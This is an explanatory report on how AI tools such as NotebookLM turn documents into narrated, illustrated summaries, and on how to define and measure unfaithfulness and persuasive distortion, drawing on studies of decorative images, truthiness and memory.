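# Faithfulness and Persuasive Distortion in AI-Generated Multimodal Summaries

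## How AI turns a document into a narrated, illustrated summary

A multimodal summary condenses one or more sources and combines at least two of text, images, speech and video. Examples include a lecture with slides and a television report on a new medical study. Since 2024, software has been able to generate the script, voices and pictures for such a summary from an uploaded file, such as a scientific paper, an annual report or a meeting agenda. People who watch the summary may never open the original file.

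Google's NotebookLM made the idea popular. It began in the summer of 2023 as a workspace where users upload documents and put questions to a large language model, an AI system that has learned to write from huge amounts of text. In September 2024 Google added Audio Overviews, in which two synthetic hosts talk about the user's documents. *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources* (Wang, 2024) describes this as a lively "deep dive" discussion. These podcasts contain only speech, so they aren't strictly multimodal summaries, but Google presented its later videos as the visual alternative to them, and both formats need a script and a voice.

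Google added pictures ten months later, in July 2025, with the first Video Overviews, which were narrated slides. The system creates new visuals for them and also takes images, diagrams, quotes and numbers from the user's documents (Wang and Bin Shafqat, *What's new in NotebookLM*, 2025). In October 2025 Google added Nano Banana, an image generator, to illustrate the videos in one of six styles, including watercolour and anime (Lo, *Video Overviews on NotebookLM get a major upgrade with Nano Banana*, 2025). Infographics and slide decks followed in November. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro in Slides, Vids, Gemini app, and NotebookLM* (2025) describes the infographic as "a single, high-impact visual" that makes data easier to digest.

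More formats have followed. Cinematic Video Overviews, which replace the slides with animation, date from March 2026. Vertical clips of about 60 seconds arrived on 30 June 2026, in an announcement that Pulse 2.0 (2026) reproduced under the headline "Doom scrolling but make it educational". By September, paying subscribers could make the clips in more than 70 languages, according to AlternativeTo's *Gemini Notebook adds short video overviews in 70+ languages* (2026). NotebookLM had been renamed Gemini Notebook in July, though most of the research uses the older name. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) presented it as the same standalone tool with deeper links to Google's other services. Users seem to like the visual formats. In a poll of 1,140 readers that ran with *Google is giving you more creative control over Gemini Notebook's video overviews* (McNeal, 2026), 30% chose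 short videos as their favourite feature and 19% chose the podcasts, though the poll reflects only the views of a technology site's readers who chose to vote.

In *AI-generated podcasts* (2026), the media scholar Jill Walker Rettberg names Skywork and ElevenLabs as companies with podcast generators similar to Google's. Some of these tools let the user edit the transcript before the audio is generated. In December 2024, Spotify added an AI-generated podcast about each listener's music habits to its year-end feature. Rettberg notes that a year after Google launched Audio Overviews, a company called Inception Point AI was producing 3,000 episodes a week at about a dollar each and needed 20 listeners per episode to turn a profit. Unlike someone who uploads a paper to NotebookLM, the audience of a mass-produced episode usually doesn't have the source.

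### From the document to the script

Turning an uploaded document into a finished video takes roughly six steps: reading the source, selecting points, writing a script, synthesising voices, making or choosing pictures, and assembling the whole. A product may combine two of these, but they are worth separating because the content lost or added differs at each step.

In the reading step, the system converts the upload into text and other data that a language model can process, then gives this material to the model along with instructions. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It is meant to base the output on the user's documents, but the model also draws on its training, and the two mix. This step can lose footnotes, table column headings, and context that an ordinary reader of the document would have. Rettberg uploaded the papers from a faculty board meeting at her university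 in Bergen, Norway, which were public and in Norwegian. The resulting podcast opened with a university whose name had been "redacted to protect privacy", then placed it "here in the US" and described its budget as a pie chart with a big slice of student tuition. Norwegian public universities charge European students no tuition and get most of their money from the government. Rettberg suspects that an earlier stage translated and redacted the papers before the script-writing stage received them, which would explain the odd opening. She thinks the tuition fees came from the model's general picture of what a university is.

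The model next selects what to include. Steven Johnson, the editorial director of Google Labs, told Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* (2024) that the prompt behind Audio Overviews instructs the model to pull out the most interesting things in the source, which he summarized as "Make it interesting; whatever it is, make it interesting." A limitation or a null result is often important but not interesting, so the model may leave it out. The magazine's reporter Allison Parshall ran one of the linguist Emily Bender's papers through the tool. The paper was an update on a project then twenty years old, and it contained a small case study on Paresi-Haliti, a language of Brazil. Bender complained about the podcast's focus, because the hosts made a big deal of the case study, as if the paper were about an experiment on that language. A check of individual facts can easily miss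 this kind of misplaced emphasis.

Most of the additions enter in the script. Johnson says that the instructions ask for helpful metaphors when the material is complicated, and that the upbeat default tone was deliberate. Parshall tried the tool on a dense physics paper about nuclear clocks, which had taken her days and conversations with about four scientists to understand. She was surprised that the summary got the general outline right. But two thirds of the way through, the hosts turned to the study's implications and what they called "Einstein stuff", and talked nonsense for about two minutes.

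Rettberg tested how much of a script can come from something other than the source by generating 20 podcasts from a PDF of one blank white page. Most of them sounded convincing. In one, the hosts read out parts of what looks like Google's own template, including an instruction to insert a detail or quotation that the listener would find memorable. In another, the model followed that instruction and supplied the quotation "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance," which Rettberg could find nowhere else. A third podcast had only "xx" where the quotation belonged, and the hosts went on to discuss xx as a mysterious recurring motif. Google has replaced the underlying models more than once since 2024, so these particular errors may not recur. But a model given a template that calls for a striking quotation will probably still tend to produce one, whether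 or not the document contains it.

Dialogue scripts have a further weakness when a model writes them one turn at a time. The model builds each host question and expert answer on the earlier turns, so an unsupported remark becomes part of the material for later ones.

### Voices, pictures and assembly

Speech synthesis keeps the words of a text but removes visual cues such as quotation marks, references and the link back to a page. It also adds a manner of speaking, which a transcript does not capture. Bender said the voices on the podcast about her paper "sound very confident, sound very knowledgeable", although the system that generated them did not understand how the work fitted into its field. How a confident voice affects listeners' beliefs has to be tested experimentally.

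Pictures raise a different problem because they have to be specific. The sentence "office workers took part" doesn't describe the workers, but an illustration of it has to show a particular person's age, build and expression, and a particular office. A typical source doesn't include these details, so the image model invents them. Video Overviews also reuse diagrams and photographs from the user's documents, so one video can show a chart that the researchers drew beside a picture that the software invented. Whether viewers can tell them apart depends on the style. They are unlikely to mistake a watercolour for data, but they might mistake a clean infographic for a figure from the source. The cinematic format leaves the most to the model. Aykroyd (2026), in *Generate your own Cinematic Video Overviews in NotebookLM*, likened Google's Gemini model to a creative director that makes "hundreds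 of structural and stylistic decisions" about how to present the material. The source document probably had no bearing on these decisions.

Assembly sets the summary's order, pace and length. A caveat kept through every earlier step can still go by in two seconds under loud music, or come at the end of a clip, after most people have swiped away. A 60-second format makes this worse because there is so little room.

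Until recently, users saw none of this before the end. On 19 October 2026 Google announced a Review toggle for slides and videos, which shows users a plan of the output, called "outline notes" or "producer notes", and lets them ask for changes. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini Notebook adds review step before rendering slides and videos*, points out that both of Google's examples, an executive summary at the front and a change in the order of scenes, are structural edits. A careful user could also ask for a missing caveat. But the review comes before any picture exists, and according to Google's current help page, *Generate Video Overviews in Gemini Notebook*, users cannot refine the notes after pressing Proceed. Slides are easier to repair because, since March 2026, users have been able to submit stylistic or factual corrections to a single slide and get a new deck back, according to Google's *New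 ways to customize and interact with your content in NotebookLM* (2026).

Google acknowledges that the results can contain errors. Wang's launch post said that the hosts "sometimes introduce inaccuracies", and an older version of the help page, *Generate Video Overviews in NotebookLM*, has a similar warning about both voices and visuals. Johnson went further, telling Scientific American that anyone who wants the most factual output from NotebookLM should get it in text, and that the audio is for something more entertaining that "may be a little bit looser" and has no citations. Sood (2026) reported in *Google just made NotebookLM a lot more useful with its biggest upgrade* that Google presented its June 2026 move to a newer model, Gemini 3.5, as a gain in accuracy and reliability.

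These warnings are honest, but they cover only inaccuracy, and other things can go wrong too. Wang also cautioned that the discussions do not give a complete or neutral picture of a topic and are "simply a reflection of the sources" that the user has supplied. The claim that they simply reflect the sources is strong, and it is hard to reconcile with twenty podcasts about a blank page or with Bender's complaint about emphasis.

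### What faithfulness means

Wang's sentence is a promise of faithfulness, which is the degree to which the source supports what a summary conveys, whether or not that content is true. Factual correctness is whether a statement is true, regardless of what the source says. People often confuse the two, which does little harm when the source is good and the summary is modest, but a summary can have either one without the other.

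*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) gives a clear example of a true but unfaithful statement. NotebookLM generated a podcast transcript from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transcript named ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. This is correct in hindsight, but ChatGPT did not exist in 2017 and the paper doesn't mention it, so the statement doesn't reflect what the paper says.

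Mentioning ChatGPT helps students see why the transformer matters, and a good lecturer would do it too. The addition would be harmless, even welcome, if the summary marked it as background. But the podcast presents the paper's claims and the model's general knowledge in the same voices and with the same assurance, so a listener can't tell from the podcast which is which. She can still recognize ChatGPT as an addition, since nearly everyone knows it is recent. The Norwegian tuition fees seem to have got into a script the same way, but that addition was false, and an American listener would have had no reason to doubt it.

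Conversely, a summary can be faithful but false when its source is wrong. Rettberg also uploaded the 1817 edition of Jane Marcet's *Conversations on Chemistry*, a beginners' textbook whose science is now partly out of date. A faithful summary would repeat the outdated chemistry, ideally noting the book's date. Silently correcting the chemistry would make the summary more scientifically accurate but misrepresent what the book says.

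Completeness is also separate from faithfulness. Dutta and colleagues had a language model score podcast transcripts from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, judged turn by turn, and on coverage of the document's main points. Two open models, LLaMA3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, scored about the same on faithfulness, but on coverage LLaMA scored 2.75 and Qwen 4.37. So a script can stick to its source and still leave much of it out. Fluent, engaging prose can also be unfaithful. Rettberg called the line about the conduit beautiful, even though it was invented from a blank page.

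### The desk study

A short example source makes it easier to compare the kinds of unfaithfulness. In the desk study, a paper invented for this report, 120 office workers used standing desks in a 12-week pilot with no control group. Their back pain fell by an average of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% interval from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 1.3. The desk study calls the result preliminary.

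They are right to. The interval gives the range of average changes that fit the data reasonably well, and it runs from slightly worse to clearly better, so it includes no change. The missing control group is the bigger problem. Sore backs often improve over three months without any help, and people who know they are trying a remedy may rate their pain lower just because they know. Without a comparison group at ordinary desks, we can't tell whether the standing desks made any difference. A sensible reader would conclude that standing desks might help a little and that a proper trial could be worth the money.

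A summary can contradict this source, for example by giving the pilot's length as 12 months. It can add something unsupported, such as that standing burns more calories than sitting, which may well be true but appears nowhere in the study. It can also overstate the findings, as in "Standing desks reduce back pain", which presents a drop in pain after the desks were introduced as an effect of the desks. That sentence also omits the hedge. A hedge is any wording that limits how certain or general a claim is, such as "preliminary" or "in this pilot".

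Omission is harder to define, because every summary has to leave things out. An omission does harm when the missing piece would have changed what a careful reader concludes from the rest. A summary of the desk study can drop "12-week" without much damage, but if it drops the control group, the 0.6 points look like a finding about desks. The categories also overlap, since cutting the word "preliminary" is an omission that overstates what remains. An important practical difference is that a checker can usually point to the sentence containing a contradiction, an addition or an overstatement, but not to one containing an omission.

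Now suppose that a system avoids all of these. Here is a plain-text summary of the desk study:

> For 12 weeks, 120 office workers used standing desks, and their back pain fell by an average of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 1.3. The pilot had no control group, and its authors call the result preliminary.

And here is a half-minute video, equally invented, in which a warm, unhurried voice reads the same four sentences over pictures.

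| Narration | On screen |
|---|---|
| For 12 weeks, 120 office workers used standing desks. | A woman stands at a desk beside a sunlit window, shoulders back, smiling at her screen. |
| Over that time, their back pain fell by an average of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. | A translucent spine glows red, then slowly cools to blue. |
| The 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 1.3. | A thick line slopes steeply downwards across a chart with no numbers on its axes. |
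| The pilot had no control group, and its authors call the result preliminary. | The same woman, now in a garden, swings a laughing child into the air. |

The two scripts are identical, and a checker who compared them with the study would find nothing to correct. The woman, the spine and the child have no basis in the study, but none of them is a statement that a checker could mark as false. The sloping line comes closer to one, though it is still unclear what the correction would be. Yet someone who watched the video could easily come away surer that standing desks work than someone who read the four sentences. When the presentation causes such a gap, it is called persuasive distortion. Faithfulness, as defined above, concerns what a summary conveys, which may be more than its sentences state, so the two summaries may not be equally faithful.

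## Belief that goes beyond the source

Measuring that gap requires a claim and two numbers. Suppose the claim, c, is that standing desks reduce back pain. An experimenter asks everyone who has watched the video how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100. The average answer is the audience's mean belief, B(c). The warranted belief, W(c), is how confident a careful, competent reader of the whole study would be in the claim, based on that study. Persuasive distortion is the part of B(c) − W(c) that the presentation causes.

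The definition mentions causes because an audience can be too sure for other reasons. Some viewers may own a standing desk and swear by it, or the script itself may overstate the result. To separate these, the experimenter gives the same four sentences as plain text to another group, chosen at random, whose mean belief is T(c). Say that W(c) is 30, the text readers average 40 and the viewers average 55, all invented numbers. Then:

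B(c) − W(c) = [B(c) − T(c)] + [T(c) − W(c)]

25 = 15 + 10

The viewers are 25 points more confident than the study warrants. The text readers are also overconfident, by 10 points, so the pictures and the voice didn't cause that part of the excess. The remaining 15 points are persuasive distortion.

This subtraction needs an adjustment when the text readers are less sure than the study warrants. If they had averaged 20, the video would have added 35 points, but the first ten would only have brought viewers up to the warranted level, so the distortion would be 25. Upward distortion is therefore B(c) minus the larger of W(c) and T(c), or zero if the result is negative.

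"Presentation" covers pictures, voice, music and pace. When a summary turns findings into a story, presentation also includes the order and some of the wording, so the comparison text has to be a plain account of the same facts. Because B(c) is an average, it can hide individual errors that cancel out. If half the viewers are 20 points too sure and the other half are 20 points too doubtful, B(c) equals W(c) even though every viewer is wrong.

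The closest precedent for this kind of measurement is research on chatbots. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct from its explanation alone. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people who read long explanations gave the right one more confidence about 54% of the time, compared with about 57% for people who saw only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure" and 50% for guessing. Hedges such as "I am not sure" lowered confidence considerably. The experiments used text and models that are now old, and they didn't test the effect of a voice or picture, but they show that extra material can make people more confident without improving their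 ability to judge.

### Choosing a baseline

The text readers are the best baseline for finding a cause. They get the same sentences as the viewers, so if people are randomly assigned to a version, the presentation explains any difference beyond random variation. But the text itself may already mislead. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts and found that most of the models generalized more broadly than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. If a script includes the unqualified claim that standing desks reduce back pain, text readers and viewers might both average 70. The comparison would correctly show no distortion from the pictures, but both groups would be 40 points too sure.

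A comparison with people who read the full source would catch this. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports on such an experiment at the University of California San Diego, with 70 participants. Those who read a chatbot's summary of product reviews said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews themselves. The summaries were text, so a study that compared a video with such a summary would have missed this 32-point difference. An intention to buy is also not quite a belief about a claim. The comparison with the source can't show which change mattered, because a summary may leave out complaints, soften the ones it keeps, or be shorter and easier to read. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that older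 models changed the overall sentiment of a text in 21.86% of cases, for example from negative to neutral.

People who read the source can also be wrong about it. W(c) is defined for a careful and competent reader, but many real readers skip the methods or don't know why a missing control group matters. A full paper is also much longer than a summary, and if length adds confidence, as it did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the paper's readers may be too sure as well.

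Experts can estimate W(c) directly, but they tend to draw on knowledge from outside the source. An ergonomist who has read twenty trials of standing desks may rate the claim on all twenty instead of on this one pilot. Experts also disagree, and some sentences are hard for anyone to rate. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) sets out categories for such sentences, including ones that have lost important qualifications and ones that merge separate pieces of the source. "Office workers felt better at standing desks" is probably hard to rate, because the study measured back pain and "felt better" could refer to that or to something else. Averaging the experts' scores would hide this ambiguity.

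A good study therefore needs at least two baselines. W(c) comes from expert ratings or from source readers who have shown that they understood the paper, and T(c) comes from text readers. With only the text readers, an experimenter can show that a video made people more confident, but not that it made them too confident.

### Lying, misinformation, persuasion and understanding

A liar says something she believes is false and intends others to believe it. Persuasive distortion can happen without a false statement or any intent to deceive. The person who uploaded the desk study may have wanted only a quick overview, and the laughing child may be in the video only because the image model associates relief from pain with happy families. Lies also don't distort anyone's beliefs if nobody believes them.

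Misinformation is harder to separate from persuasive distortion because researchers disagree about what it is. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) cites a survey of 150 specialists, of whom 43% defined it as "false and misleading information" and 30% added that people spread it unintentionally. If being misleading is enough, the desk study video might count as misinformation. But we normally judge misinformation against the facts, and persuasive distortion, like faithfulness, against a source. If a large trial later shows that standing desks do relieve back pain, the video's viewers will have been right, even though the pilot didn't justify their belief.

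A summary can legitimately raise viewers' belief by presenting the source's own evidence. If the desk study had included a control group, for example, and a video emphasized the comparison with that group, viewers would have good reason to be more confident. An advertisement for standing desks may be manipulative, but unless it claims to represent a study, it has no source to distort.

Pictures can also help people understand. An animation could show the 95% interval crossing the line for "no change", and viewers who hadn't followed the numbers would probably become less sure that the desks work. Better understanding raises belief in the claims a source supports and lowers belief in those it doesn't, while added conviction without understanding raises belief in both. An experiment has to ask about both supported and unsupported claims to tell these two effects apart.

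### Two reasons for saying "true"

Signal detection theory separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of things from their readiness to give one of the answers. In an invented example, people read a summary and then mark claims as true or false according to the source. Those who see only text accept 70% of the supported claims and 40% of the unsupported ones. Another group sees the same text with images and accepts 76% and 46%.

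The proportion of supported claims that people accept is the hit rate, H, and the proportion of unsupported claims that they accept is the false-alarm rate, F. The calculation first turns each into a z-score, which gives its position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, use the standard formulas for true and false headlines, and they work equally well for supported and unsupported claims:

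d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Discrimination, d′, is zero when people can't tell supported from unsupported claims, and grows as they get better at it. The response criterion, c (unrelated to the claim c above), is negative when people lean towards saying "true" and positive when they lean towards "false". For text alone, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78, and c is −(0.524 − 0.253)/2, or about −0.14. Adding images changes these values as follows.

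| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Text with images | 76% | 46% | 0.81 | −0.30 |

People's ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones hardly changed. The response criterion roughly doubled in size, so they were more willing to say "true" whether or not the source supported the claim. Experiments on the truthiness effect, in which people judge a claim true more often when a related but uninformative picture appears beside it, test for this kind of shift.

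The experiment needed to test both supported and unsupported claims, because the first alone would have suggested that images improve learning and the second alone that they mislead. Misinformation research has had a similar problem, though there the results for false items made an intervention look helpful. Bad News is an online game that teaches players to spot the tricks of fake news, and early studies found that players trusted false headlines less afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that a later reanalysis found that, in all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of news in general and no better at telling true from false. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated one of the two exceptions with 150 Indian participants, varying which headlines came before and after the game, and found no change in scepticism or in the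 ability to tell true from false.

Whether being more willing to answer "true" does any harm depends on how many of the claims are supported. If half are supported, both groups in the example get 65% right. If nine in ten are supported, the images raise the score from 69% to about 74%, but only because "true" is usually the right answer. If one in ten is supported, the images lower the score from 61% to about 56%. So a general increase in belief might look harmless in a test based on a good textbook but do damage when the source is a preliminary study surrounded by optimistic claims.

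### Can accurate sentences make an unfaithful summary?

The video's narrator reads four accurate sentences. To call the video unfaithful anyway, one needs an argument such as this:

1. A summary is faithful only if the source supports what the summary conveys.
2. A summary conveys more than its sentences state, because people draw conclusions from its selection, its order and its pictures.
3. The source may not support those conclusions, even if it supports every sentence.
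4. So a summary can contain only accurate sentences and still be unfaithful.

The opening premise is a matter of definition. Much of the research on summaries uses a narrower definition, under which a summary is unfaithful only if it says something that doesn't follow from the source. Readers may prefer that definition, but misleading summaries that it counts as faithful would still exist and would need another name.

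There is good evidence for the next two premises, at least in text. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) used a language model to reorder the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. In one of their examples, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the reordered version, the outing comes first and seems to have provoked the violence. People who checked a sample of 200 rewritten summaries judged that at least 96% had changed in meaning and at least 98% kept the events themselves intact. FactScore, a method that checks each fact separately, did no better than chance at telling these versions from the faithful ones. It used a small model from 2024, but a stronger model wouldn't fix the problem, because the method doesn't check the order of events.

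Zheng and colleagues set out to mislead, however, so their results don't measure how often summaries mislead by accident. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) studied 1,600 summaries from 16 systems that were not designed to mislead. The systems made the summaries by copying sentences or fragments from news articles. Human annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. Most of these involved a word such as "he" or "but" cut off from what it referred to, which confuses readers more than it misleads them. Another 4.9% of the summaries had no such fault but were still misleading. In one, about an eating contest, the selected text could make readers think the football players and wrestlers had won.

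The argument is harder to apply to pictures. A picture can convey a finding or just make viewers surer, and only what it conveys bears on faithfulness. The steep line in the desk study video conveys that pain fell steadily and by a lot, which the study doesn't support. Many viewers would probably report this if asked what the study had found. The scene of the woman swinging the child may convey no finding. If viewers can't name anything it conveyed about the study but come away surer that the desks work, it has caused persuasive distortion without, strictly, making the summary unfaithful. Asking viewers both what the source found and how sure they are would help to separate the two effects.

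Suppose a large, well-run trial warrants a belief of 90, a text summary leaves readers at 75, and adding a decorative picture raises viewers to 85. The picture contains no evidence, but it brings people closer to the warranted belief. The definition doesn't count this as a distortion, which seems correct because viewers are still not overconfident. But the picture would presumably add the same ten points to a weak claim. Putting such pictures in every summary would therefore make beliefs about strong studies more accurate and beliefs about weak ones less accurate, so the practice needs testing on both.

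A dull format can have the opposite effect by keeping people from taking in good evidence. Suppose listeners hear a monotonous reading of the same trial and average 60, while people who read the same words average 80. Listeners are 30 points below the warranted belief, and the monotonous delivery caused 20 of those points. This is the same fault with the sign reversed. If the plain text itself bores people, T(c) will be low too, and only a comparison with W(c) will reveal the problem. People are often too doubtful of true information. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis with 303 estimates of this bias, found that participants were slightly better at rating false news as inaccurate than at rating true news as accurate. An attractive format may sometimes correct for this.

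Audiences can also misread a fair summary. Some people will hear "0.6 points on a ten-point scale" and remember that pain fell by 60%. If readers of the text make this mistake as often as viewers, the pictures aren't the cause, and the writer could fix the sentence by adding that 0.6 points is a small change. If viewers make it more often, perhaps because the spine on the screen turned completely from red to blue, the presentation caused the extra mistakes, even if the words were fair.

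No presentation is neutral, not even plain text, so a sceptic might say it makes no sense to single out pictures for blame. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people real Amazon products with an AI summary of the reviews and some of the reviews themselves, and varied which came first. The summary had more influence when people saw it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. Since order alone can change how much a text summary influences people, plain text is not a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of a video.

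But the definition doesn't need a neutral format. W(c) depends on the study's design and results, and a pilot without a control group gives weak support to a causal claim however it is presented. Every format, including text, can be judged by how far from W(c) it leaves people, and some formats will leave them closer than others. The objection weakens any study that uses text readers as its only baseline, because that study can only report distortion relative to text. It also gives a reason to ignore very small gaps, since careful readers won't agree on W(c) to the nearest point.

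### When the error is in the audience's memory

Finding every mistake in a summary doesn't show how those mistakes affect readers. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied both the mistakes and their effects in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They used two animated clips of a red car that turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips are nearly identical, but one has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

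They first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 factual, neutral summaries, five from each model for each clip. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. The missing collision is remarkable, but two short clips and one prompt are too few to give a general error rate for AI video summaries.

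In the memory experiment, people watched one of the clips, read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later, and then took a test with two choices per question. The final analysis covered 328 people. After an accurate summary, 83.6% correctly recalled which road sign they had seen, compared with 44.8% after a misleading one. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), which credits the researchers' universities as its source, gives the same percentages. People who had merely forgotten the sign would have guessed right about half the time, so at least some people must have taken the sign from the misleading summary. It made no difference whether the researchers said an AI or a person had written the summary.

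The researchers introduced the errors themselves by editing AI-generated summaries, removing the details that differed between the clips and inserting AI-written text about the wrong sign. The experiment therefore shows how a planted error affects memory, not how omitting the collision would have affected it. The summaries were also text only and contradicted the video, so they are an example of ordinary unfaithfulness rather than persuasive distortion. Still, the experiment shows that having seen the source is poor protection against a false summary, at least a day later and for a detail like a road sign. Someone who has read the desk study could presumably still remember it the way the video described it.

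Not every experiment has found such an effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes one in which misleading AI summaries produced slightly more false memories than honest summaries or none, but the difference could have been due to chance. A chatbot that included the misinformation in a conversation had the strongest effect. Small differences in the material or timing may greatly affect the results.

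Images can also lead people to believe things that go beyond the source. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), an experiment with 200 people, those who saw AI-edited versions of pictures they had already seen reported an average of 3.8 false memories out of a possible 12, compared with 2.3 for those who saw the pictures unedited. Turning the edited pictures into AI-generated videos raised the average to 4.6. People who saw AI-generated videos of the unedited pictures, which added only movement, averaged 2.8, but the paper doesn't list the difference between this group and those who saw the unedited stills as statistically significant.

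## Decorative images and the feeling of truth

The AI-edited pictures that gave people false memories showed things that were not in the originals, but a decorative image need not contain any error. It is related to a claim but gives no evidence for or against it, so psychologists call it non-probative. The woman smiling at her standing desk is an example, because an image model could have drawn her the same way even if the desks had made people's backs worse. Psychologists first reported the truthiness effect of such images in 2012 and named it after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes "from the gut, not books". Most of the experiments used photographs and isolated facts, so applying their results to an AI-generated video requires several further assumptions.

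### One photograph, two opposite claims

The first experiments tested judgments about celebrities. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed 92 psychology students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities, one at a time. Half the names were fairly familiar and the rest were obscure, and half the celebrities were still alive. Each student saw half the names alone and half with a photo of the person at work. The photo of John Key, then the country's prime minister, showed him at a podium with microphones and a flag. The students had three seconds to judge whether each celebrity was alive.

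Half of the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" for every name, and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". Photos made students more likely to answer "true" to either claim. If students had treated a photo of a man giving a speech as weak evidence that he was alive, photos would have made them reject "dead" more often. Newman and colleagues therefore concluded that the pictures had biased people towards "true" rather than towards "alive". A repeat with 48 Canadian students and new names had the same result. By a standard measure, photos accounted for about 5% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the New Zealand answers and 19% in the Canadian ones. The effect appeared mainly for obscure names and was too small to distinguish from chance for familiar ones, although only the Canadian data showed a reliable difference between the two.

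The researchers gave some of another 54 students a written description in place of each photo, such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions raised "true" answers about as much as the photos did, so the effect can't depend on people trusting cameras to record something real. This also means that a text summary can contain decoration. A sentence about the sunlit office where the desk study took place might have some of the picture's effect, so the plain text that serves as a baseline for a video should leave such details out.

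The last of the 2012 experiments tested general knowledge instead of claims about celebrities. Seventy students judged claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches", and half of the claims came with a photo of their subject. A photo of macadamia nuts doesn't show what they are related to, but photos again increased the number of "true" answers. The increase was clearest for difficult claims, which people get right about half the time, as they would by guessing.

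Photos shifted the response criterion in these experiments, and later work by the same group found no consistent change in discrimination. This pattern resembles the invented example of text with and without images.

The effect can persist after the photo is gone. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), Fenn and colleagues asked people to judge trivia claims, half of them with photos, and then to judge the same claims 48 hours later without photos. People were still more inclined to believe the claims that had originally appeared with a photo, by about as much as before. However, some people may have remembered and repeated their first answers, which would preserve any difference from the first session.

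King-Nyberg (2025), in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, avoided that problem. In most of this thesis's six experiments, one group first looked at claims and photos without judging whether anything was true. Five to ten minutes later, they saw the claims alone and judged them. This procedure is closer to watching a video and answering questions afterwards. In a statistical model of the combined data, people called an estimated 80% of the claims true if they had seen them with a photo, and 75% if they hadn't. In one experiment, the first phase showed only the photos, and they had no detectable effect later. A picture apparently has to appear with a claim to make it seem truer, so scenery shown between two points in a video may have little effect on whether people believe either one.

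Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024), in *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*, tried to repeat the 48-hour result with 98 people online and found no truthiness effect in either session. But King-Nyberg calculated that a standard experiment needs roughly 255 people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect, so they could easily have missed it with 98.

### Why an irrelevant picture might help a claim

The favoured explanation is processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in information. Someone who reads the claim about macadamia nuts has to bring the nuts to mind. The photo helps her do this, so she takes in the sentence more easily than she expected. She notices the ease but not its source. Statements that are familiar or fit with what she already knows are usually easy to take in too, so she treats the ease as a sign that the claim is true. Repetition, rhyme and clear colour contrast between print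 and background also make statements easier to process, and experiments have found that each makes statements seem truer.

A different explanation is that the picture supplies pseudo-evidence. People who are asked whether a claim is true tend to look for reasons to say yes, and they can look for those reasons in a photo. Newman, Garry and colleagues, in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), had a few pilot participants think aloud. One of them, looking at the photo of macadamia nuts, decided to say yes "because they kind of look like peaches". The participant treated the resemblance as evidence, although it is a poor reason to think the two are related.

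The picture might also confuse viewers about where a detail came from, which psychologists call a source-monitoring error. A viewer of the desk study video could later remember relieved, upright office workers and forget that software had invented them. King-Nyberg reasoned that people who judge a claim while looking at the photo can see what might be influencing them and correct for it, so the effect should be larger when people judge the claim later, without the photo. The effect was not significantly larger for delayed judgments in any of the six experiments. An analysis that pooled five of them found a small increase, which King-Nyberg did not consider meaningful. This is weak support for source confusion, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because people may fail to notice a photo's influence even while they are looking at it.

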